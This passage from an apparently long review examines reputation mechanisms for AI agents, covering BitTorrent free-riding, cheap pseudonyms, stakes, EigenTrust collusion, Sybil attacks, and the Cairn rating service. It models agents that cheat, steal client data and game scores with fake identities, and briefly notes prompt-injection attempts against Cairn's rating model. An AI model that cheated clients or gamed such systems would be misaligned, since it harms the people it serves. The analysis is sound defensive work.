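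This client beat a standard one in 12 of 15 public swarms, although the researchers tested each swarm only once. They also measured average download times in test swarms of about 300 peers, with different shares of free-riders.

| Share of free-riders | Free-riders' time (seconds) | Ordinary peers' time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 741 |
| 10% | 823 | 872 |
| 40% | 1,299 | 1,290 |
| 60% | 1,720 | 1,581 |

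Free-riding was advantageous while it was rare, but it slowed everyone down as it spread. Once free-riders were in the majority, ordinary peers did better than them because they could still earn upload slots from each other. Ordinary peers in these tests kept uploading after they finished downloading, which probably made free-riding easier than it would be in a swarm where peers leave at once.

Some free-riders also disconnected and returned as new peers to erase their record. When they made up 10% of the swarm, this raised their average download time from 823 to 852 seconds. Sirivianos and colleagues suspect that it interfered with the trials through which honest peers find each other, so data spread more slowly through the whole swarm.

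An attacker has more to gain from running several identities at once. Levin and colleagues calculate that a peer posing as ten can expect ten times as many trial slots. Many clients refuse a second connection from the same internet address, which stops most home users but not an attacker who controls many addresses.

Levin and colleagues also designed a way for newcomers to earn their first piece rather than get it free. Suppose A and B are already trading when a newcomer asks A for a piece. A sends it encrypted and tells the newcomer to forward a copy to B. Once B confirms that the right data has arrived, A releases the key. Because the newcomer can't decrypt the piece until it has delivered a copy to B, A doesn't need to trust it or know how many identities it has.

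Few BitTorrent users seem to have gone to much trouble to cheat. Ganga (2010), in *Sharing Incentives for Lazy Free-Riders in BitTorrent and the BarterCast Reputation System*, reports that lazy free-riding was common but determined free-riding was seldom observed.

### Leaving after the download

The simplest way to contribute less is to close the program when the download finishes. A peer with the whole file needs nothing from the others, so they can no longer reward or punish it. Meulpolder and colleagues found that 20% of peers on The Pirate Bay left immediately and 44% stayed for less than an hour. Better ranking rules do not solve this problem, which Levin and colleagues left open.

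Private communities solved this problem by bringing back registered identities and, in at least one case, a form of payment. Members need an account, often by invitation only, and administrators track how much each account uploads and downloads. One community in the study, PolishTracker, required members to keep sharing each file for 48 hours or until they had uploaded as much as they had downloaded. Another, TVTorrents, charged one credit for each byte downloaded and paid at least one for each byte uploaded, which amounts to an internal currency.

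Meulpolder and colleagues measured 508,269 peers in two public and three private communities. Median download speeds were three to five times higher in the private ones. The median peer there kept sharing for 17 to 20 hours after finishing its download, compared with about two to five hours in the public communities. The private communities' rules may not explain the whole difference, because these communities also attract heavy users with fast connections. In TVTorrents, one of the private communities, peers soon got nearly all their data from others that had already finished, so piece-for-piece exchange hardly mattered.

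Upload quotas caused problems of their own. *User behaviors in private BitTorrent communities* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that about 80% of the active swarms in one community had nobody downloading. Members left their programs running for long periods to meet the quota, but often had no one to upload to, so the time they spent sharing had little relation to the amount of data they uploaded. Because the quota rewarded uploads that others wanted, a willing member could fail to meet it when there was too little demand.

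### Which dealings between AI agents would fit

For BitTorrent's method to work between AI agents, they must be able to split an exchange into parts that take little effort to provide and are easy to check on arrival. Each agent must keep wanting something from the other for long enough that it would lose more by losing its partner than it would gain by withholding one part. Other partners must also be available, but not so many generous strangers that an agent can get all it needs from free trials. Two agents that swap small pieces of software, each with tests that run in seconds, could come close to meeting these conditions.

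The data-cleaning job from the first section does not. Suppose the client gives a cleaner one minute of computing time for every hundred rows it returns. This limits how much computing time a cleaner can take without returning anything. But the client has no hash for a correctly cleaned row, because nobody knows the right answer until somebody has done the work. It can see how quickly rows come back, but not whether they are right. If it ranked cleaners as BitTorrent ranks peers, it would favour the fastest, which might be the least careful. Splitting the job can also make the result worse, since a cleaner may miss a duplicate if the two copies are in different batches.

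The client could check part of the job by planting ten errors whose corrections it already knows. A cleaner that has a one in five chance of missing each error has only a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of correcting all ten. This tests only for the kinds of error that the client thought to plant, and a cleaner that secretly copies everyone's address would still pass. The client may discover such harm long after the exchange, and can then respond only if it can still recognise the cleaner.

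## When an agent can discard its name and start again

In many open systems, an agent can easily escape a bad reputation by taking a new name, a practice called whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who joined an online support group and falsely claimed to have an eating disorder. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another group.

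Suspicion keeps out some of these people, but it also hurts honest newcomers. After a hoax in a group for parents of premature babies, a coordinator began checking that members really had premature babies, and the suspicious atmosphere put off some new arrivals. Friedman and Resnick asked how much cooperation can survive when names are free, and who is made worse off.

### The dues that newcomers pay

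Their model uses the same prisoner's dilemma as *CoopEval*, with one point subtracted from every score. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get 0. If only one player defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. Members of a large population play in random pairs each round. Everyone can see every move made under each name, but nobody can pay anyone else or vouch for them. After each round a fraction α of the members leaves for good, and the same number of newcomers arrives.

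If names are permanent, members can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round. A defector gains 1 point but can expect to lose 2 in the next round, so cooperating is better. This arrangement fails if members can change names freely, because a defector can return under a new name and everyone will cooperate with it.

Members could instead agree that any defection ends cooperation for everyone, permanently. Nobody would then gain by defecting, but one typing error or one malicious member would be enough to end cooperation. Resuming cooperation after a few rounds doesn't help much, since somebody in a large population makes a mistake in almost every round.

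Friedman and Resnick propose treating newcomers worse than established members. A newcomer cooperates with any established member, but the established member sometimes defects. Two newcomers cooperate, as do two established members in good standing. Established members must defect against newcomers often enough that an agent loses at least as much by becoming a newcomer again as it gained by defecting under its old name.

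Suppose α is 0.1, so that members stay for ten rounds on average, and let q be the share of rounds in which established members collect dues. A defector has a 0.9 chance of still being there in the next round, now as a newcomer. If it meets an established member that collects dues, it loses 2 points compared with keeping its old name. If it meets another newcomer, it loses 1 point, because it can no longer collect dues itself. Its expected loss is therefore

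0.9 × q × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71q.

This must be at least 1, the gain from defecting, so established members have to collect dues in about 58% of rounds.

An honest newcomer can then expect −0.05 points in its first round, compared with 1.06 for an established member. It recovers some of the difference later by collecting dues from others, but over its whole stay it scores about half a point less than if everyone had always cooperated. The average score per round falls by α / (2 − α), or about 5%. Honest newcomers are penalized although they have done nothing wrong, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

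Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where mistakes happen. Established members must do better than newcomers, on average, or some newcomer would gain by defecting and starting again under a new name. Every defection lowers the players' combined score by one point. Having established members defect against newcomers creates the gap with the fewest points lost, because it takes points from one group and gives points to the other. The model assumes complete and accurate records, so the loss comes only from the ability to change names freely.

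Dues can take many forms. People who trade cards for the game Magic by post expect a trader without a reputation to send first. On eBay, a seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping. A cleaner with no history could do its first job for free, which requires no payment system.

An entry fee for each name would also discourage agents from starting again, and members would no longer need to mistreat newcomers. But a fee high enough to deter rich members can keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which some members feel the loss of money only a hundredth as much as others do. With α at 0.1, the fee must be about 111 points to deter the rich members from defecting. The poor members can expect to earn only 10 points during their whole stay, so they would never join.

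### Names that a person can get only once

Friedman and Resnick's own remedy is a name that each person can obtain only once in a given arena, such as one marketplace or one set of support groups. An intermediary issues the names without learning who uses which, by a cryptographic method called a blind signature:

1. The applicant creates a new pair of keys, a private one for signing messages and a public one that lets others check the signatures. The public key will serve as the new name.
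2. The applicant multiplies the public key by a random number, which hides it, and sends the result to the intermediary in a message signed with their real identity.
3. The intermediary checks that this person has never had a name in the arena, and signs the hidden key without being able to read it.
4. The applicant removes the random number. The intermediary's signature remains valid for the public key underneath.

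Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing a sealed envelope that contains a letter and a sheet of carbon paper. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, but the signer never sees what the letter says. An intermediary could still guess who owns a name by watching which one appears just after each application, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs.

People can still use ordinary, replaceable names, but other members have good reason to defect against those who do. Anyone who wants to be trusted therefore uses the single-issue name, and a cheat who ruins that name cannot get another. Members can then cooperate with newcomers from the start, which eliminates the 5% loss.

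This remedy brings back registered identities, although only the intermediary checks them, and only once. It fails if people can borrow other people's identities. For software agents, the name would have to belong to the person or firm behind the agent, because one owner can run any number of copies. Somebody must also decide how large each arena should be. In a larger arena, a banned cheat loses more and clients have more history to judge by, but a single name links activities that its owner may want to keep apart.

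### Starting small with each partner

Dues also depend on records, because members have to know who is new. Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, studied a community with no information about anyone's past. Strangers meet at random and decide whether to keep dealing with each other. Cooperation is still possible if partners first test each other with small dealings and cooperate fully only if the test goes well. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) give the example of an employer who gives a new team small tasks before large ones.

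A simplified example shows why this deters cheating. Suppose a job of size 1 brings each partner 1 point if both are honest, and brings a cheat 2 points. A cheat loses its partner but finds a new one in the next round, and there is always a 0.9 chance of another round. Every new partnership must begin with a certain number of jobs a tenth of the normal size, with gains a tenth as large. The table compares the expected total points for an agent that has already passed this test of small jobs.

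| Small jobs at the start | Stay honest | Cheat once and start again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

Two small jobs are enough here, and an agent does no better by cheating during the test either. If a cheating agent could gain 5 points from a full-size job instead of 2, partners would need seven small jobs.

Two honest partners would both gain more by skipping the test and starting at full size. But if every pair did this, agents would lose nothing by starting again, and they would gain by cheating. Ghosh and Ray found that the presence of short-sighted agents, who care only about the present, prevents this. Because a stranger might be one of them, each pair has its own reason to start small, so anyone who leaves a good partner loses by doing so. Replacing short-sighted agents with patient ones therefore has a very different effect from making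 the patient ones more patient, because it also removes some of the danger that makes testing worthwhile.

Friedman and Resnick consider slow starts more wasteful than dues. Both partners lose value while their jobs are small, whereas with dues an established member gains some of what the newcomer loses. But slow starts require only that partners recognise each other from one job to the next, without public names or records.

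*Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (Deb, 2008) proves that cooperation can be an equilibrium even among strangers who see only the results of their own dealings and can announce names that nobody can verify. Like the theorem in *CoopEval*, this result shows that cooperation is possible, not that agents will arrive at it. Friedman and Resnick's model also allows full cooperation with free names, as long as nobody ever makes a mistake.

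### A good reputation as something to steal with

In the small-jobs example, an established partner always had the same amount to gain by cheating. In practice, an agent with a better reputation gets more work and can therefore steal more. *Tempting the Agent* models this problem. Its agent earns fees, so the model includes payments, but its names are replaceable and nobody vouches for anyone. These are the quantities involved:

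| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | Reputation level, from 0 to 1: how good the agent's ratings are |
| M | Depth of record, from 0 to 1: how much recent evidence supports the ratings |
| v | Traffic: the value of the work that clients entrust to the agent in one round |
| f | Fee that an honest agent earns per unit of traffic |
| θ | Share of the traffic that a cheating agent can take |
| β | Discount factor |
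| C | Re-entry cost: what an agent pays to start again after cheating |
| S | Stake per unit of traffic, which a cheat forfeits |
| a | Holding cost: what it costs per round to keep one unit of stake locked up |

Traffic increases with both F and M, and in the paper's numerical examples v is the square root of F × M. An agent with ratings of 0.9 has traffic of 0.3 if its depth is 0.1, and 0.9 if its depth is 0.9.

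In each round the agent either works honestly or steals what it can. An honest agent earns (f − aS)v, minus the cost of its effort, and its ratings depend on how good its work is. A cheat gains (θ − S)v − C and then starts again with very little traffic. The discount factor, β, is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often. An agent with a β of 0.9 gets clients about half as often as one with a β of 0.95, since 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.90.

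More traffic makes honesty more valuable, because the agent can expect higher fees in every later round, but it also increases the amount the agent can steal now. A better reputation therefore makes an agent more trustworthy only if the value of honesty grows faster than the amount the agent can steal.

### When cheating pays

The comparison is easiest when reputations change very slowly. In the limit, an honest agent keeps the same traffic forever and has no reason to spend anything on effort. Its expected total is

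(f − aS)v / (1 − β).

A cheat expects

(θ − S)v − C + βR,

where R is the value of starting again with a small amount of traffic, v₀. After restarting, the agent can work honestly, which is worth (f − aS)v₀ / (1 − β), or cheat in every round, which is worth ((θ − S)v₀ − C) / (1 − β). R is the larger of the two.

Take the paper's baseline values: θ is 0.7, f is 0.06, C is 0.05 and v₀ is 0.01, on a scale where the highest possible traffic is 1. There is no stake. If β is 0.9, an agent that has restarted does better to be honest, so R is 0.06 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.006. Cheating pays when

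0.7v − 0.05 + 0.0054 > 0.6v,

which means when v is above 0.446. An agent with ratings of 0.9 gets that much traffic once the depth of its record reaches about 0.22. With less traffic, the agent could not steal enough to make up for the re-entry cost and the lost fees.

If β is 0.95, the right-hand side becomes 1.2v, and honesty is better at every level of traffic. The table gives the totals for these two cases and three others.

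| β | Re-entry cost | Stake | Honest / cheating total at v = 0.2 | Honest / cheating total at v = 1 | Cheating pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.24 / 0.10 | 1.20 / 0.66 | never |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.66 | above v = 0.446 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.54 / 0.35 | never |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.76 | always |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 1.20 / 0.83 | below v = 0.266 |

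Without a stake, each extra unit of traffic adds f / (1 − β) to the value of honesty and θ to the value of cheating. These are equal when β is 1 − f/θ, or about 0.914. A better reputation makes an agent less tempted to cheat when β is above that value and more tempted when it is below. In the second case, the agents with the best records pose the greatest risk to clients, which is how the two eBay sellers in the first section could use their good ratings to offer a fake painting.

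The last two rows show how much depends on the re-entry cost. When starting again is free, an agent can steal 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 every round under a series of new names, over ten times the honest fee of 0.0006. With a β of 0.9, it gains by cheating at any level of traffic. With a β of 0.95, agents with little traffic still cheat, but those with traffic above 0.266 would lose more future income than they would gain by cheating.

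Raising the re-entry cost to about 0.105 would make honesty the better choice at every level when β is 0.9. This cost can include the effort of becoming established again as well as any fee, so the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model can serve the same purpose. But honest newcomers have to make that effort too. On open registries such as ERC-8004, discussed below, the name itself costs almost nothing.

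### Stakes as a deterrent

A stake works differently, because an honest agent gets it back. In the third row of the table, the agent deposits 0.3 for each unit of traffic and pays a holding cost of 0.02 per unit of stake per round, perhaps because it could have lent the money out. If it cheats, it takes 0.7 but loses the 0.3 deposit, leaving a gain of 0.4. Honesty is the better choice at every level of traffic, although the holding cost equals 10% of the honest agent's income.

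With these values, a stake of about 0.07 per unit of traffic is enough to keep an agent with a β of 0.9 honest. An agent that cared only about the current round would need a stake of about 0.60. Concern for future work therefore replaces most of the stake, even when that concern is not enough by itself to keep the agent honest.

Raising the stake S can make an agent with a lot of traffic more tempted to cheat if a, the holding cost per unit of stake in each round, is greater than 1 − β. An honest agent pays aS in every round, which adds up to aS / (1 − β), while a cheat loses S only once, so under that condition keeping the stake forever costs more than forfeiting it. In the slow limit, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat, as long as the holding cost per unit of stake is lower than the fee per unit of traffic. A system can reduce the holding cost by paying interest on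 deposits or by accepting assets that have few other uses.

Stakes also affect the quality of honest work. When reputations change from round to round, a higher stake lowers the most profitable level of effort, because it makes future work less profitable. An agent with high ratings also has less reason to make an effort, since further improvement brings in little extra work. A client could therefore get an agent that never steals but does mediocre work. A longer record encourages effort, because good ratings attract more clients when more evidence supports them.

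### Keeping a damaged name

An agent that has cheated may not want a new name. *Tempting the Agent* compares forcing a cheating agent to restart under a new name with letting it keep its old name and giving it a bad rating. An agent that keeps its name also keeps its past ratings, and one bad rating may hardly lower its average.

Suppose F and M are both 0.9 and each round counts for a tenth of the record. Under the paper's formulas, a theft reduces F to 0.81 while M stays about the same, so traffic falls from 0.90 to 0.86. A forced restart would reduce traffic to 0.01. The beta formula from the first section has the same weakness. A cleaner with 98 good jobs and no bad ones scores 0.99, and one theft lowers the score only to 0.98.

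The paper also solves the full model, in which reputations change and agents can rebuild them, and measures the share of combinations of F and M for which an agent gains by cheating. That share is generally smaller when the agent must restart than when it keeps its damaged name. Higher stakes and higher discount factors also generally reduce it.

When names are free, the most severe punishment is to make an agent start again as a newcomer, because it can escape anything worse by changing its name. That still deters cheating, but a system that averages a theft into a long record punishes the agent even less. To get the full deterrent, clients must recognise serious misconduct and refuse to deal with the name at all, whatever its average. They then also need some defence against false accusations.

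### What the model leaves out

In the model, every theft has immediate consequences, but if real clients miss a theft, the agent keeps both its reputation and its stake. In the first row of the table, a β of 0.95 made everyone honest. If clients detected only half of all thefts, an agent with full traffic that stole in every round until someone caught it could expect a total of about 1.30, compared with 1.20 for honesty. Cheating yields more than honesty when clients detect fewer than about 54% of thefts.

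The slow limit also overstates the usual harm of a restart, because in that limit the agent never regains its traffic. If the agent could rebuild a good reputation within a few months, cheating would be more attractive than the table shows.

Only one agent in the model acts strategically. The clients respond to F and M in a fixed way and keep giving an agent more work even when this gives it a reason to cheat. Clients that understood this incentive could limit how much they entrusted to any one agent. In the second row of the table, keeping each agent's traffic below 0.446 would make honesty the better choice, although clients would then need to find more agents they could rely on. The model also leaves out Sybil attacks, which are a problem for any system that pools reports.

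This also assumes that the agent calculates perfectly. The language models in *CoopEval* did not respond to reputation as the theory predicted, and an agent that ignores its future might steal even when it would gain more by being honest.

Where no money changes hands, f stands for whatever an agent gains by being chosen, such as computing time or help with its own tasks. The stealable share θ covers anything it can misuse, such as private data or access to a client's accounts. If being chosen is worth little to the agent, it has little reason to protect its reputation. With an f of 0.01 and θ still at 0.7, a better reputation makes an agent less tempted to cheat only if β is above about 0.986, so it would have to expect clients very often. Clients also cannot demand a stake without payments, but they can make newcomers prove themselves, start with small jobs, or give each agent less to steal.

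## Pooling reports from many agents: EigenTrust and Cairn

Agents often have little or no direct history with a potential counterparty. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied x402, a system that lets programs pay for online services as they request them. In 51.1% of the buyer-provider pairs that did business over 90 days, the buyer paid only once.

Pooling reports helps because a cleaner that is new to one client has usually worked for others. Suppose a market has 1,000 clients and 1,000 cleaners, and each client has used 20 cleaners. Each client has used only 2% of the cleaners, but the average cleaner has worked for 20 clients. If all the clients share their experience, a client can consult about 20 reports on a cleaner it has never used.

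But reporters can lie, and some may not exist, like the cleaner's ten invented customers in the first section. A system that pools reports therefore needs a way to determine how much to trust each reporter.

### How EigenTrust weighs reports

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced a way to score peers in file-sharing networks where some peers answered almost any request with a fake file. These networks had no payments, and peers went by opaque names. EigenTrust gives more weight to reports from peers with good scores, on the assumption that peers who share real files also give honest reports.

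Each peer i first counts its good downloads from peer j and subtracts the bad ones. The result is sᵢⱼ, and peer i treats negative totals as zero. It then divides each total by the sum of all its totals:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0).

These normalised scores add up to 1, so a peer has a fixed amount of trust to share out and can't increase its influence by praising its friends repeatedly. The drawback is that a cheat and a stranger both get zero.

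The next step combines the reports. If tᵢ is peer i's current score in the whole network, peer j's new score is

tⱼ = c₁ⱼt₁ + c₂ⱼt₂ + … + cₙⱼtₙ.

Changing the scores changes the weight of everyone's reports, so the calculation has to run again. Each round multiplies the list of scores by the same matrix of normalised reports. The scores normally settle on fixed values, which form the matrix's principal eigenvector, the source of EigenTrust's name. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, they settled in fewer than ten rounds.

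One can also picture the result using a walker who moves from peer to peer, choosing each step according to the current peer's reports. A peer's score is the share of time the walker spends at that peer.

### An example with three peers and a colluding pair

Suppose peers A, B and C have exchanged files. The table shows each peer's total for the others, with the normalised score in brackets.

| Reporting peer | About A | About B | About C |
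|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 (0.75) | 2 (0.25) |
| B | 5 (1.00) | – | −2 (0) |
| C | 2 (0.50) | 2 (0.50) | – |

Each agent starts with a score of 1/3. In the first round, A gets all of B's score and half of C's, for a total of 0.50. B gets three quarters of A's score and half of C's, or about 0.42, and C gets a quarter of A's, or about 0.08. Further rounds bring the scores to 0.47 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.12 for C.

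An attacker now joins with two identities, D and E. D sends C one good file, so C's normalised scores become 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for D. D and E each give all their trust to the other. The walker can enter this pair through C but can never leave, so A, B and C lose about 2.4% of their remaining weight in each round until D and E have all of it.

EigenTrust prevents this with pre-trusted peers, a few participants that the designers know to be honest. In each round, a fraction a of the weight goes directly to them:

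t ← (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap.

Here t is the list of scores, Cᵀ applies the normalised reports, and p divides the reserved weight among the pre-trusted peers. The walker now sometimes jumps from any peer back to a pre-trusted one. If A is the only pre-trusted peer, the scores settle as follows.

| a | A | B | C | D and E together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
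| 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

A closed group's total score is (1 − a)/a times the weight that outsiders' reports assign to it, however many identities it contains. A hundred more fakes behind D would share the same 0.08. A larger a limits collusion more strongly, but it also makes everyone's score depend more on what the pre-trusted peers know.

D still benefits from inventing E. When a is 0.20, D scores 0.044 with E's praise, compared with 0.017 if it were on its own and made no reports. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes the same two-identity attack on personalised PageRank, a closely related method.

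### What the simulations found

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 60 ordinary good peers, three pre-trusted ones and a varying number of malicious ones. The malicious peers connected to the best-connected members, which brought them many requests. When they made up 40% of the network and peers chose sources at random, about 87% of downloads were fake. EigenTrust reduced this to about 10%, and about half of those fakes came from mistakes by good peers. Results were similar when the malicious peers formed a chain to rate one another highly, and the system still worked when they made up 70% of the network.

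In a network with 20 malicious peers and 53 good ones, the malicious peers did the most damage when they sent real files in half of their uploads, and 28% of all downloads were then fake. In another strategy, some malicious peers, called spies, sent only real files and used the reputation they earned to recommend others that sent only fakes. With about 500 real uploads, attackers using this strategy got peers to download around 5,000 fake files, twice as many as when each attacker sent both real and fake files.

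The weighting assumes that peers who provide good files also report honestly, but the spies do not. In Jøsang's terms, they deserve functional trust, because their files are good, but not referral trust. EigenTrust uses one score for both, and a spy can keep its high score indefinitely because it never sends a bad file.

The simulations also assumed that the network calculated every score correctly. In practice, a peer can't be trusted to calculate its own score, because it could lie. EigenTrust has several other peers calculate it, chosen by a hash of the peer's identifier, and takes a majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a group controlling over 40% of the network could influence the outcome.

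Attackers can also exploit how EigenTrust treats newcomers. Newcomers start with a score of zero, so the system reserves 10% of download choices for peers with that score. An attacker could fill this group with thousands of identities, replacing each one after it sends a fake file, and honest newcomers would almost never be chosen. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new member solve a puzzle that a computer cannot solve, but that doesn't help when the honest newcomers are also programs.

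EigenTrust also does little against rare but serious harm. A peer that sends a virus in one of every hundred uploads would keep a high score. That rate of betrayal could be far too high for AI agents with access to private data.

Much of the protection against collusion comes from the pre-trusted peers. Kamvar and colleagues found that without them, peers could greatly raise their scores by forming a collective. The designers choose the pre-trusted peers because they know them from outside the network, for example as its founders or first users. The designers have therefore built a small social graph into the system, and it fails if one of the chosen peers joins the attackers.

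### Why the score has to start somewhere

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) showed that some starting point of this kind is unavoidable. A reputation score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of reports, so that swapping two participants' names would swap their scores. According to the summary of the theorem in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), no symmetric score is proof against false identities, but some asymmetric ones are.

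An attacker can exploit symmetry by copying the whole network. The attacker invents one identity for every real peer and has the fakes report about each other exactly what the real peers report about each other. The records then contain two identical networks. A symmetric score must give the most trusted peer and its copy the same result, so the attacker gains a top reputation without dealing with anyone. A score that rates everybody equally would withstand this attack but would be useless.

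A client can use its own past dealings to tell the two networks apart, because it has dealt only with members of the real one. It can then give weight to a report only if a chain of dealings connects the reporter to the client.

One such score uses maximum flow, the largest amount that could pass through the network from the client to the agent being scored if the dealings behind each link set its capacity. As in SybilGuard, the links between honest agents and fakes limit the flow to the fakes, and links among the fakes do not raise that limit.

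An asymmetric score can still be abused. Stannat and colleagues point out that maximum flow passes Cheng and Friedman's tests, because no single fake can outscore the attacker or overtake anyone who ranked above the attacker. But the client may calculate each fake's score separately. Suppose an attacker does 10 hours of work for the client and then invents 100 partners, each of which supposedly did 10 hours of work for the attacker. Each fake scores 10, no more than the attacker itself. If the client does 10 hours of work for each fake, it gives away 1,000 hours in return for 10.

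### Using past payments as the starting point

*Anduin* applies this approach to payments. The client starts with a provider it has paid, looks for other buyers that have paid it too, and sees which new providers those buyers have used. Suppose the client has paid a translator $40, and another buyer has paid the translator $25 and a cleaner $60. This route gives the cleaner a score of 25, the smallest of the three amounts.

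A dishonest cleaner could create a fake buyer that pays it $1,000, and it would lose nothing because the money comes straight back. The payment adds nothing to the cleaner's score unless the fake buyer also pays the translator, and the cleaner can't recover that money. If its fake buyers pay the translator $10 in total, the cleaner can gain at most 10 points, however many fake buyers it creates. Ramji and colleagues prove this limit assuming the attacker controls none of the providers the client already uses.

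Three versions were tested on 813 buyers that later paid a provider for the first time. The best version put the provider that the buyer chose at the top of its list in 22.8% of cases, out of an average of 381 candidates. Ranking providers by their number of customers did so in only 3.7%. Ranking them by how many of their customers shared a provider with the buyer was about as accurate, at 23.2%, but an attacker could take first place on all 813 lists for $358. Under the best version, this would cost $8,259, a fifth of what the buyers had spent.

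The protection is weaker for a single valuable target. An attacker could spend only $291 to rank first for the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612. That would be cheap if the buyer was about to place a large order or share valuable data. The limit also applies to each provider separately, so the same payments to the translator could support several dishonest cleaners at once. The test measures whether a score predicts which provider a buyer will choose, which is weaker evidence than a measure of whether the work was good.

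A client without payments could still base trust on the work that agents have done for each other, as in the model that Stannat and colleagues study. An attacker would then have to do real work for agents that the client has dealt with. In either case, a client with no history would have to begin with a recommended list or take a risk on a stranger.

In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano considers agents that can occasionally do each other favours but can barely tell when they have received one. His protocol resists exploitation and achieves nearly the best collective result for these agents. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups want different things. This suggests that poor feedback alone does not rule out useful pooling, at least in theory.

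### Cairn's evidence-backed ratings

AI agents can write reports that are much more informative than a count of good and bad downloads. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm et al., 2026) presents Cairn, a service where agents rate the data sources, tools, services and other agents they use. An agent checks the existing ratings before it uses something and adds its own rating afterwards.

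Each rating is a number from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), and a written guide describes the levels. The reviewer can add an explanation, the task it was doing, what went wrong and measurements such as how much text the tool made it process. It also weights the rating, normally by 1 if it used the tool and 0.5 if it only inspected it. An add-on for the coding agent Claude Code can produce ratings automatically by showing each tool's output to a small language model. A prompt injection, text written to give an agent new instructions, could manipulate that model too, so the guide instructs it to rate any such attempt 0.

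Cairn modifies the beta formula by weighting ratings and discounting old evidence. It keeps two totals, α for good evidence and β for bad evidence, both starting at 1. A rating s with weight w adds ws to α and w(1 − s) to β. The amount by which each total exceeds 1 halves every three days, because a tool that worked last month may since have changed or broken.

The second change is to pull scores based on little evidence towards 0.5. If n is the total weight of the remaining evidence, α + β − 2, Cairn calculates a confidence value

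c = n / (n + 3)

and reports the score

c × α/(α + β) + (1 − c) × 0.5.

A single rating of 0 therefore lowers a new tool's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. Nine perfect ratings raise it to 0.81 with a confidence of 0.75. If nobody rates the tool again, the score falls to 0.71 after three days and 0.55 after nine. By then the confidence is 0.27, below Cairn's default minimum of 0.3, so Cairn no longer recommends the tool. An agent that looks the tool up by name still sees both the score and the confidence, so it can distinguish a tool with mixed reviews from one with hardly any.

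Bad evidence fades just as quickly. Nine ratings of 0 give an agent a score of 0.19, which recovers to 0.49 after two weeks without further ratings. An agent with a bad record can therefore get most of the benefit of whitewashing by waiting, without changing its name. Letting bad ratings fade may be acceptable when they came from a broken tool that somebody has since repaired, but it is a poor way to deal with theft.

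### How Cairn performed against dishonest agents

Chard and colleagues simulated agents that chose each other for tasks and then submitted ratings. The researchers repeated each simulation 100 times, using a constant of 5 instead of 3 in the confidence formula. When some agents made honest mistakes at different rates, the final scores differed from the agents' true success rates by only 0.017 on average.

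| Behavior | Result |
|---|---|
| Always giving wrong answers but rating others honestly | Almost perfect detection when agents chose partners at random |
| Giving every other agent a rating of 0 | Few false accusations while slanderers were a clear minority, but nearly universal ones as they approached half |
| Helping and praising only one's own group, and rating everyone else 0 | Reliable detection while the group was a minority, then a rapid collapse |
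| Giving correct answers at first, then wrong ones | 95% detected within the simulated period |

Cairn's ability to identify agents that always gave wrong answers also depended on how clients chose partners. Its F1, a measure that equals 1 when a system catches every such agent and flags no others, was 1.00 when clients chose at random and 0.94 when they favoured agents with higher scores but still tried others. F1 fell to 0.07 when clients used only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2.

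Strict clients stopped giving work to suspicious agents, so they also stopped producing evidence about them. This left Cairn with too little evidence to distinguish offenders from agents that nobody had tried. Clients didn't necessarily receive more wrong answers as a result, because the filter also kept the offenders out. A shared record needs some clients to keep testing doubtful agents, as BitTorrent does with its trial slot, but each client would rather leave that to someone else.

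A separate test covered 218 real tools and data sources. Given a description of an agent's task, Cairn had to find the tool or data source the agent had used. The correct one appeared in the first five results 65% of the time, but only 34% of the time for tools with mostly negative reports, because descriptions of failures resembled the task less closely. An agent that searches by task may therefore miss important warnings.

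The production case came from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Chard and colleagues used the language model Gemma-4-31B to rate about three comments by each of 5,000 active agents. On average, 73% of the agents scored above 0.65 and about 10% below 0.35. The low scores mostly reflected careless or self-promoting comments, although the model also found 18 attempted prompt injections. The ratings barely correlated with the agents' upvotes, which suggests that popularity on the platform was a poor guide to quality. On a sample of 3,306 comments, ratings from a second model, Claude Sonnet, largely matched those from Gemma.

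This shows that language models can apply the guide consistently to real agents. It doesn't test Cairn's resistance to dishonest reporters, because the researchers ran the judge themselves. Agreement between two models is also limited evidence that an agent would be reliable in an actual deal.

### What Cairn assumes about its reviewers

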